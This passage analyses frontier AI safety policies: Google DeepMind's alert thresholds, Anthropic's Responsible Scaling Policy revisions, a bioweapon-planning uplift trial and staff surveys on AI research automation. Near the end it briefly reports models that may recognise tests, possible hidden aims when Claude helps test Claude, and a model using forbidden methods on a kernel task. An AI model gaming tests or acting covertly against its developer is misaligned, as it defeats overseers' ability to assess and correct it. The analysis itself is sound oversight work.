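| Gap between alert and critical level | No size given; "significantly below" in the May 2025 model card | No size given | "Marginally earlier" |
| When Google tests | Regularly, and after an exceptional jump | For a new frontier model's first external release, and after a material gain in performance | Before the first external release; again only if a material gain could also undermine the case for accepting the risk |
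| If progress outruns the buffer | Test more often or adjust the alert threshold | Same | Same |
| If the model proves far from the critical level after an alert | Add further assessments | Same | May update the alert threshold |

The gap appears to have shrunk between May 2025 and April 2026, but two adverbs are weak evidence of that. "Marginally" comes from a glossary that Google added in version 3.1, and whoever wrote it may not have meant to announce a change. Google's list of changes for that version includes the glossary but not a smaller buffer. The list also includes stronger recommended protection of model weights against theft.

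None of the three versions gives a testing interval in months, so outsiders can't work out how large the buffer should be. The second condition in version 3.1 also leaves more to judgment, because Google can skip the full assessment even after finding that an updated model has improved materially, if it believes the improvement doesn't affect the case for accepting the risk. It may use lighter tests to check this.

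### Why the threshold can move

A fixed alert threshold would become unsafe if progress accelerated. In the invented hacking test used earlier, danger began at a score of 50% and the alert threshold was 34%, which allowed for a gain of 8 points between tests. If the expected gain doubled to 16 points, the developer would have to lower the threshold to about 26% or test twice as often. Google's clause on adjusting the threshold allows either change, and either would preserve the safety margin.

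A developer can also raise the threshold. Suppose a model scores 40% and sets off the alert, and the specialists then decide that danger begins at 70%. The same formula now gives an alert threshold of about 54%, so the model no longer triggers it. The margin is as large as before if the specialists are right, but the alert will come too late if danger begins at 50% after all. Either way, the developer can truthfully report that the model did not reach the alert threshold.

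Under a clause added in version 3.1, Google DeepMind may update an alert threshold "to ensure the safety buffer remains appropriate" if a model sets off the alert and Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is distant. This is reasonable because an alert that goes off for every leading model, as the cyber alert did from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, stops being informative. But the clause also lets Google change a threshold just after a model has reached it, and the company doesn't commit to announcing such changes.

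Something similar had already happened with the alert threshold for weapons of mass destruction. Deep Think reached it in August 2025, although Google later concluded that the model had not reached the critical level. Three months later, under a newer framework, the newer Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold. It had improved on a set of laboratory biology questions and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting, so a loss of ability probably doesn't explain the result. Google DeepMind attributes it to a method that estimates additional harm in the real world instead of looking mainly at capability.

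The new method may well be better. Google drew on preliminary results from a randomised trial in which novices attempted physical laboratory work with help from language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also kept its safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro. But it didn't publish a score for Deep Think under the new method or for Gemini 3 Pro under the old one, so outsiders can't tell whether Google corrected an oversensitive alert or relaxed its rule.

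### What outsiders would need to see

Google has not published how many tasks a model must solve to reach the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it by solving 4 hard tasks. In the later report, Google writes that solving 11 "takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold", but this could be the same threshold or a much higher one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI developers, records that a model crossed the alert threshold but not the critical level. Without knowing the threshold, an assessor can repeat this verdict but can't check it against the scores.

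To make its alert threshold checkable, Google would have to publish it before the tests, along with the score it associates with the critical level and the progress it expects before the next round. If it changed the threshold, it would need to apply the old and new thresholds to the same models under the same test conditions, and give the date and reason for the change. Google withholds its weapons threat models to prevent misuse, which is a fair reason to keep the content of tests secret. But that reason hardly applies to disclosing that the cyber alert threshold is, for instance, 4 hard tasks out of 12, since Google already publishes the scores.

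Another weakness is that people can use a preview of a model before Google DeepMind publishes its detailed technical report. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the company publishes one such report per model family, after the models become generally available. The card gives the main results, and on its *Frontier Safety* page Google refers readers to its safety reports for the full results. But even the Gemini 3 Pro safety report has only a few sentences on the 13 harder tasks that decided the cyber question, and Google wrote that it hoped to give more details later.

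## Anthropic's scaling policy: test intervals, safety buffer and successive rewrites

Google doesn't publish how often it tests or how far apart its two thresholds are. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published both figures in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to retest a model each time the model's "effective compute" grew fourfold, and it tried to design tests that would trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. It also pledged to pause if its safeguards weren't ready by then. By 2026 Anthropic had dropped both figures and the pledge.

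### The 2023 rule

Anthropic describes itself as the first major AI company to publish such a policy and credits the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of a deliberate catastrophe, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks testing for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

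Each level required two kinds of safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed containment measures, mainly protection against theft of the model's weights. Before anyone inside or outside the company used the model, it needed deployment measures, such as misuse filters and prolonged attacks by expert testers. If Anthropic couldn't meet these requirements in time, it had to pause training or delay the release, and it promised to manage its finances so that it could afford the pause or delay.

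Effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a developer would have needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. If a developer uses three times as many operations and its methods are three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. The operation count in the EU's AI Act would reflect only the threefold increase in operations. Anthropic planned to track effective compute through metrics such as cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

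Anthropic had to test its models after each fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also had to test every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can improve a model after the main training is over.

### Why the buffer was larger than the interval

Let D be the effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold buffer, the tests trigger at D/6. The worst case is a model that is just below D/6 at one test and therefore passes. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, to

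4 × D/6 ≈ 0.67D

The test is now due, and the model is still a third below the dangerous level. Training can continue by another factor of 1.5 while the testers finish. With a fourfold buffer, the same model would have reached D by the time of the test.

This calculation includes only the growth that Anthropic can see. Suppose the testers miss a good way of prompting the model, so that its true ability corresponds to h times the effective compute they think it has. The worst case is then 0.67hD, which is above D as soon as h exceeds 1.5. Most models would trigger the test somewhere short of the worst case. If every point between D/6 and 0.67D is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, then for values of h from 1.5 to 6,

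chance that the model is already dangerous = ln(h/1.5)/ln 4

The chance is 21% with a hidden gain of 2, 50% with a gain of 3, and 100% with a gain of 6. These values of h are only illustrations, but they show that the usable margin was much smaller than the headline figure of six.

A sudden gain in training causes a similar problem, because it can carry a model well past the fourfold increase in effective compute that should trigger a test. If a new method raised effective compute tenfold in one step, a model just below D/6 would jump to about 1.7D with no test in between. A new tool or prompt might make a model more capable without changing its loss. The gain would then not show up in the effective compute figure, and nobody would look for it until the next three-monthly test.

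Anthropic knew it could not determine the true upper limit of what a model can do. It counted a model as ASL-3 if extra work costing less than 1% of the training budget could bring out the dangerous ability. It wanted testers to use close to its best elicitation techniques. If a released model turned out to be stronger than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses. If a model passed the next level during training, Anthropic would lock down the weights and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to consider deleting them.

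When a test triggered and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had been, staff could write a new one, but training could resume only after Anthropic had published an updated policy. The board had to approve the update after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

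### The lapses Anthropic reported

With version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic published a list of four ways in which it had fallen short during the first year:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
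- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. This is easy to believe for the delay, since three days would add less than 2% to effective compute even if it grew ninefold a year. The missing techniques matter more because they create the kind of hidden gain that uses up the factor of 1.5. Anthropic thought a large underestimate was unlikely and recorded the details in an internal report.

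The missing buffer was a flaw in the rule itself. To place a test at D/6, testers have to predict from today's score what a model will do after sixfold growth. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't do this with confidence using its techniques, and it had relied on rough predictions instead.

Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how further scaling and research would change a model's abilities. The published evidence supports the view that Anthropic made this change because of what it had learned, since it had tried to apply the sixfold figure and disclosed that it could not. But outsiders no longer had a stated margin to check.

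The evidence for the longer interval is weaker. Anthropic extended it from three months to six on the grounds that frequent deadlines had led to rushed tests. They may have, but a three-day delay doesn't show that the teams needed three more months. At ninefold growth a year, six months adds a factor of three, which would have fitted within the old buffer. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, six months would add a factor of nine. The fourfold trigger, which was still in force, should have required a test well before then if the compute measure registered the growth. Neither learning nor commercial pressure clearly explains this change.

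### How the versions differ

The table combines the text of version 1.0 with the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force in mid-November.

| Version | Tests or reports | Buffer | Thresholds | If safeguards aren't ready | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Tests every 4x in effective compute and every 3 months | 6x | Safety levels, with tests set in advance | Pause training or delay release | Board approves changes to the policy, including its tests |
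| 2.0 (October 2024) | Tests every 4x or after 6 months of post-training gains | No figure; informal forecasts | Capability thresholds, with a case that the model is far enough below them | Pledge kept | Board no longer approves tests in advance; Responsible Scaling Officer has wider duties |
| 2.1 and 2.2 (March and May 2025) | No change listed | No change listed | Extra weapons threshold; AI research threshold split in two | Pledge kept; ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | No change listed |
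| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Report every 3–6 months | None | Described in words, without fixed tests | No general duty to pause | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust if the case depends on rivals' risks |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same | None | Weapons and AI research thresholds reworded since 3.0 | Same | Same, but the Trust also approves outside reviewers |

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the first rewrite, kept the pledge. The company could still deploy or store a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place, and version 2.2 kept these conditions. But version 2.0 required staff to argue that a model was far enough from danger, whereas version 1.0 had treated a model as acceptable until it triggered a predefined test. Whether the new rule is stricter or looser depends on how demanding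 the people who judge the argument are.

Version 2.0 also turned the threshold for self-copying into a checkpoint that led to more tests instead of automatic safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold before it understood the threat well, and that models at that level didn't need ASL-3 safeguards. It presented this as a judgment and cited no new result, so the reason for the change remains unclear. The revision also added a threshold for models that can speed up AI research, so it is hard to describe the rewrite as simply a loosening.

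Anthropic made two smaller changes shortly before the original commitments would have applied. In 2023, it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It withdrew the promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that an attacker who wanted help with a weapon would more likely get round the model's filters than steal its weights. That same month it applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution. Both arguments are reasonable, but both changes also spared the company work, and the published record doesn't show which explains the changes.

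### What replaced the pledge

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect since 24 February, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two can differ widely. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider range of uses. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even a well-funded team couldn't get significant help from the model or steal it. Anthropic expects that to require security close to the fourth of the five levels defined by the research institute RAND. It does not commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

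Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its goals for better safeguards. The company calls them public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its own progress. One goal was to find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters using an internal method that worked at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a target date of 1 January 2027 and reached the goal on 6 October 2026. Outsiders can check a dated goal like this more easily than a sixfold buffer. But Anthropic may also revise its goals, and missing one doesn't automatically stop a release.

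Risk Reports cover all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. They set out the risk that remains after safeguards, state whether Anthropic thinks it has crossed a threshold, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about models that might act against their developer's intentions on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

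This format suits evidence that no single score can summarise. It also leaves the tolerance band without defined limits, because Anthropic doesn't specify in advance which result would make a release unacceptable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether the argument is good enough. They must then inform the board and the Trust.

Outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that Anthropic itself places above its AI research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. Since version 3.2, the Trust has been able to demand a review in other cases. That amendment gave more power to a body outside the management, so commercial pressure is a poor explanation for it. Version 3.4 reduced openness inside the company. Anthropic now has to show the unredacted report to at least 200 employees,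 rather than to all staff with regular clearance, as before. Its stated reasons were its own growth and the sensitivity of the information. Those could fully explain the change, but it also leaves fewer people able to object.

### From ignoring competitors to depending on them

Anthropic gradually changed how it accounted for its rivals when assessing risk. In 2023, it compared the risk from its models with a world without other companies' language models, so that one dangerous product could not excuse another. It warned that including rivals' models in the baseline could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state scaled AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. It would then consult governments and explain its decision publicly as far as possible.

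By mid-2025, as the Frontier Model Forum reported, Anthropic's framework allowed it to reconsider its safeguards if competitors lacked comparable ones. Version 3.0 went further and made the duty to delay itself depend on competitors. In version 3.4, that duty applies in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those above the AI research threshold:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
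- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match their level of safety and delay until it does.

Neither situation covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, so Anthropic has neither duty in such a race, even if all its other rivals are careful. The duties also lapse when the evidence about competitors is unclear, which is likely to be common, since companies keep their unreleased models secret. A rule designed for caution would have kept the duties in force unless there was clear evidence that they should lapse. Anthropic does state that it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances, and it made explicit in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it wants.

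If Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because rivals already pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. If the industry-wide risk is high, Anthropic must also explain how the comparison with rivals affected its decision and what it has done to warn the public.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic defends the change mainly by arguing that the total risk depends on all developers. It says that if it paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, made the same argument, according to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* (2026) adds that Anthropic blamed the speed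 of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

Its other reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. TuttoTech reports that the biology tests could neither rule out nor demonstrate a high risk, so they did not work as red lines that the public and other companies could agree on.

Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for governments and AI companies to trust any such commitment in future. He credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the rewrite inside the company, considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In a second post, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time, so readers must trust the company instead of the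 text. He cites Peter Wildeford's view that voluntary self-governance will largely have failed if Anthropic does not meet the standards it recommends to everyone else. Some observers also feared that risk would now rise gradually, with no single point that would set off an alarm.

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that the thresholds are ambiguous. The company had already reported in 2024 that it couldn't measure its safety buffer. This ambiguity is a reason to replace fixed tests with broader arguments, but it doesn't justify abandoning pauses, since a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could just as well pause sooner.

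The evidence points to competition as the reason Anthropic ended the pledge, and the company gives the same reason. It was not reacting to a harmful pause, since it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The problem was not new either, since Anthropic had considered competitors' models in 2023 and decided not to count them. The record can't show which kind of competitive pressure led to the change. A company afraid that careless rivals would shape the technology could make the same change, and give the same explanation, as one afraid of losing customers.

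### Slowing down without a rule

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its AI research threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, within nine months of adopting the new structure, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The company was still "evaluating the implications". It had narrowed the threshold's definition in July, but this did not keep it from declaring the threshold met. Earlier in November, UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* (2026) had reported that the company was considering another update to the policy, to keep humans in control of AI development.

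According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic then voluntarily postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work had not progressed enough. It also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company announced this in the same month as its stock-market listing, so commercial interest doesn't explain everything it does. In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argues for slowing down and for laws to limit the speed of self-improvement. He hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Until then, Anthropic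 chooses how long each delay lasts, whereas under the 2023 rule a pause had to continue until the safeguards were ready.

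## Anthropic staff judgement when scores did not settle the question

Most of Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities can only rule a danger out. If a model fails one of these "rule-out" tests, staff conclude that it is too weak to pose the danger, but a pass doesn't establish that the model is dangerous. A "rule-in" test can establish that, but such tests are much harder to run and usually need a trial with human participants. A model that passes the rule-out tests without passing a rule-in test falls in a tolerance band, where people have to judge whether it is dangerous.

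Test scores did not settle whether Anthropic's models had reached two of its thresholds. In May 2025, staff could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could help someone make a biological weapon, so Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards. By November 2025, Anthropic could no longer use test scores to rule out that its models could do a junior AI researcher's job, and it gave more weight to surveys of its own researchers.

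### The trial of Claude Opus 4

A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The baseline was what those people could have done with the tools of 2023. A model over the threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards.

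In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic describes a trial that measured such help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps. Of the seven developers compared in Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025), only Anthropic had reported any such trials.

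The group without Claude scored 25% on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%.

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it = 63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

Anthropic reported an uplift ratio of 2.53 for Opus 4 and compared it with two thresholds. An uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4 was just below the lower threshold. The group using it would have reached 2.8 with an average score of 70%.

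Seven percentage points is a small distance for groups of this size. Anthropic attaches ±13 points to both averages without explaining what the range stands for, and the uncertainty of the ratio depends on the answer. A rough 95% interval is

2.53 × exp(±1.96 × √((a/25)² + (b/63)²))

where a and b are the standard errors of the two averages. If the 13 points describe the spread among individual participants, and each group had nine, the interval runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are already 95% margins for the averages, it runs from 1.4 to 4.4, and if they are standard errors, from 0.8 to 7.6. All three intervals include 2.8. Even on the most favourable reading, a model with a true uplift of exactly 2.8 would score 2.53 or lower more than a quarter of the time.

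Staying below the upper mark of 5 isn't reassuring either, because no model could have reached it in this trial. The group without Claude scored 25%, so even a group with perfect plans would have shown an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also names an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but doesn't define it. If it means the difference between the two groups' average scores, no model could have reached that mark either, since the largest possible difference was 0.75.

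Other features of the trial suggest less danger. Every participant made at least one critical mistake, whether or not they used Claude. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, which takes practical skill, materials and persistence, so Anthropic calls written trials substantially weaker stand-ins for real attempts. It still kept similar thresholds, to be conservative.

### Why Anthropic tightened without proof

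The trial was one of several tests, and their results conflicted. The table shows results from the main tests that had a stated threshold, for Opus 4 and for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model Anthropic released at the same time.

| Test | Mark | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Uplift of 2.8 or less acceptable; 5 or more significant extra risk | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
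| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 64% |
| Weapons knowledge | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA-order screening | A complete working design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 scored above the rule-in mark on one virology task. That score alone indicated that the model had reached ASL-3, but Anthropic didn't treat it as decisive. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. Deloitte's biosecurity staff also questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

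Because the evidence was divided, the outcome depended on the burden of proof. As Anthropic noted when it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, its policy required them unless it had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but the safeguards applied because it could not rule this out.

Staff could have argued for releasing Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards because 2.53 is less than 2.8, but they decided that such a narrow pass was not enough. Given the width of the intervals, they read the trial correctly and applied the safety margin as it should be applied.

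Anthropic had also made caution easier by preparing early. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began putting the safeguards in place before any model required them, because it expected one of its next models to. Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, called the release the policy's first real test. It would have been a harder test if the safeguards had not been ready, because Anthropic would have had to either delay the launch or argue that the model was safe enough.

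Anthropic's staff relied on their judgment as well as the scores when they released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Both of its virology scores fell between 50% and 80%, the range in which Anthropic's own rule calls for more evaluation. On two of the three readings of the margins, the interval for its uplift also includes 2.8. Of the marks in the table, only the 80% mark on the first virology task separates Sonnet 4 from Opus 4, and a score below that mark was not enough to rule out the danger. Anthropic chose ASL-2 mainly because Deloitte's testers found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The participants had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, but Anthropic didn't expect further testing to change the decision, and it may well be right.

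A few weeks later, Ho and Berg (2025) took up the broader problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* Anthropic concedes that it isn't sure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. It had called the stricter safeguards "precautionary and provisional", which left it free to remove them if later evidence showed that Opus 4 was harmless.

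A precautionary designation protects people only if the safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that screens conversations, which nobody had noticed at the time. Anthropic then raised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

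### When models passed the research tests

The second threshold concerns AI that does AI research. If models could take over much of that work, progress might become too fast for developers to assess the risks of each new model. Under the policy in force until February 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company then needed ASL-3 security and a written case that it had contained the risk of the model pursuing its own harmful goals.

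Anthropic had built tests for this purpose. One asked the model to speed up a kernel, the code that performs a model's core calculations. In its best run, Opus 4 made the kernel about 73 times faster, short of the 100 times Anthropic had set for the hard version. Another suite contained scaled-down versions of projects Anthropic's researchers had worked on. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would let it confidently rule out the threshold. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.44, and Opus 4 scored lower.

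These margins disappeared within months. In the card for Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic reported a speed-up of 252 times and a score of 0.604 on the suite. It argued that the tests covered short tasks that a junior researcher might face in a day, whereas the job also requires seeing complex work through over long periods. This is a good argument about the job, but it also means that a harder test was needed, and Anthropic didn't have one ready.

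Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 and scored 0.612. It sped up the kernel 190-fold with Anthropic's standard setup and 427-fold with an experimental one. The older model had exceeded 190-fold with the standard setup, so the setup mattered more here than the difference between models. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take a human expert about 40 hours. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and that it would probably stop using them.

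Opus 4.6 still scored below the threshold on a few tests. One task was to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. Opus 4.6 passed 66% of the complex checks and Opus 4.5 passed 69%, both short of the 90% threshold, which Anthropic also equates to about 40 hours of expert work. This is evidence against full automation, but one unfinished task is weak evidence about an entire job.

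Public tests have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which models rerun published research. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, agrees that existing benchmarks are insufficient. But it adds that outsiders depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of that inside evidence.

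### What Anthropic asked its staff

Anthropic had already surveyed its researchers about Opus 4. All of them agreed that it couldn't do an entry-level researcher's work, and most of the test scores supported that conclusion. The surveys on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 mattered more because the tests were no longer informative, but Anthropic changed the sample, the question and the rule for interpreting the answers between those two surveys.

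| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, its programming tool | 16, including people in general research and maintenance roles |
| Question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | With three months of better tools, is it more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher? |
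| Mark set in advance | Ruled out if fewer than half say yes and the median productivity gain is below 3 times | None |
| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 |
| Median productivity gain | 100% (twice as productive) | 100% |

The wider sample gives a better picture of the whole job, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. The question about better tools helps avoid underestimating a model that lacks only a good setup. But Anthropic acknowledges that people who use a model less know less about it.

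The main difficulty is how the number of respondents who called replacement likely or already possible fell from five to zero. Anthropic contacted all five. Some had given inconsistent answers, such as that the model could replace a researcher but couldn't handle a week-long task even with help. According to Anthropic, each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection.

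This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't follow up in the same way with the eleven who had answered "unlikely", some of whom may also have misunderstood the question. Following up with only one side could only move the total in one direction. METR (2026) reviewed the survey and found that one of the five never directly gave the answer that Anthropic counted. An accurate result would have been fifteen people who considered replacement unlikely, some of them after a follow-up, and one who gave no direct answer.

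If Anthropic had reused the mark from its previous survey, it could have published the five dissenting answers as they stood, without the follow-up, and still ruled the threshold out. Those five were 31% of the 16 answers, and the median gain was well below 3 times, so the first answers would have met that mark. The comparison is imperfect because the two surveys asked different questions.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) finds a more serious flaw in the answer options. The lowest probability a respondent could choose was "unlikely", defined as less than 50%. If all 16 respondents had believed there was a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a researcher, which would be alarming, the result would still have been a reassuring 0 of 16.

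The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The introduction described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thinks both could have led respondents to understate the model's abilities. Because of its own controlled trials with programmers, METR is also sceptical that people can judge how AI affects their work. Respondents' estimates of the productivity gain from the same model ranged from 30% to 700%, which supports this doubt.

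METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but much of the evidence that persuaded it did not exist when Anthropic decided to release the model. METR relied substantially on its own test results and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence.

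### What staff can see that tests miss

The critics' case against the survey is strong, but Anthropic still had reason to listen to its staff, because people who work with a model every day see failures that no one has turned into a test. Respondents reported that Opus 4.6 struggled to revise a plan after learning something new, lost track of large codebases, and missed consequences of its changes that the automatic checks didn't cover. They also doubted that it could manage a week-long task with the usual ambiguities or weigh the organisation's priorities. A benchmark with a clear goal and a fixed scoring rule leaves out these difficulties.

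Anthropic also examined how its developers used Claude and found many research tasks that Opus 4.6 failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures are better evidence than a yes-or-no opinion because other people can examine them. Anthropic shared examples with METR, which said that these examples and other unpublished information lowered its estimate of the risk.

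The staff's observations are therefore more useful than their verdict. A respondent who watches a model fail for two hours has learned something specific, but answering the survey then requires a forecast about tools that don't exist yet. The respondents also work for the company that wants to release the model, and many of them probably own part of it. Even an honest employee who is unsure where the threshold lies may choose the interpretation that causes less trouble.

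METR recommends surveying more people, wording the questions neutrally, and either offering an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting respondents choose any percentage. Anthropic could go further by setting the threshold before the survey, following up with respondents on both sides, and having an outside group conduct the interviews. All of these steps take little effort compared with building a month-long research test.

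In his review of the Opus 4.6 card, Mowshowitz thought it was probably right to release the model under ASL-3 but wrote that the system for deciding this had broken down. He considered other developers' systems worse. That seems fair. Anthropic published the first answers to its survey and called its case more tenuous than for any earlier model, and outsiders could hardly have criticised it without those disclosures.

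### Checks on the judgment

Anthropic limited the consequences of a wrong answer by doing much of what the threshold required anyway. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised to write sabotage risk reports that met the higher level's standard for future models that surpassed Opus 4.5. Such a report assesses whether a model might secretly act against its developer and whether the safeguards would stop it. Anthropic said it made this promise because it didn't want compliance to depend on difficult and subjective assessments of what a model can do. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 security, so the report met the other main requirement.

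The approach resembles the Opus 4 decision, but the timing was weaker because the sabotage report came out after the model was on sale. Opus 4's additional safeguards were active from the first day, in May 2025. The Opus 4.6 report appeared on 10 February, after release, according to the changelog in a later edition of that model's card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). If the report had found a serious problem, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model.

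At Anthropic, several teams test a model and write a capability report, which a separate Alignment Stress Testing team criticises. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive then decide. Anthropic also uses the highest score from any version it tested during training, which helps prevent it from choosing a conveniently low one. However, everyone involved is an employee, and the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue.

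Another problem is that Anthropic increasingly uses Claude to test Claude. Under time pressure, staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the software used to test it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with hidden aims could exploit this, though it found no sign of such aims. A separate Claude-based review caught the model using forbidden methods on the kernel task, a problem that people had previously found by reading the records.

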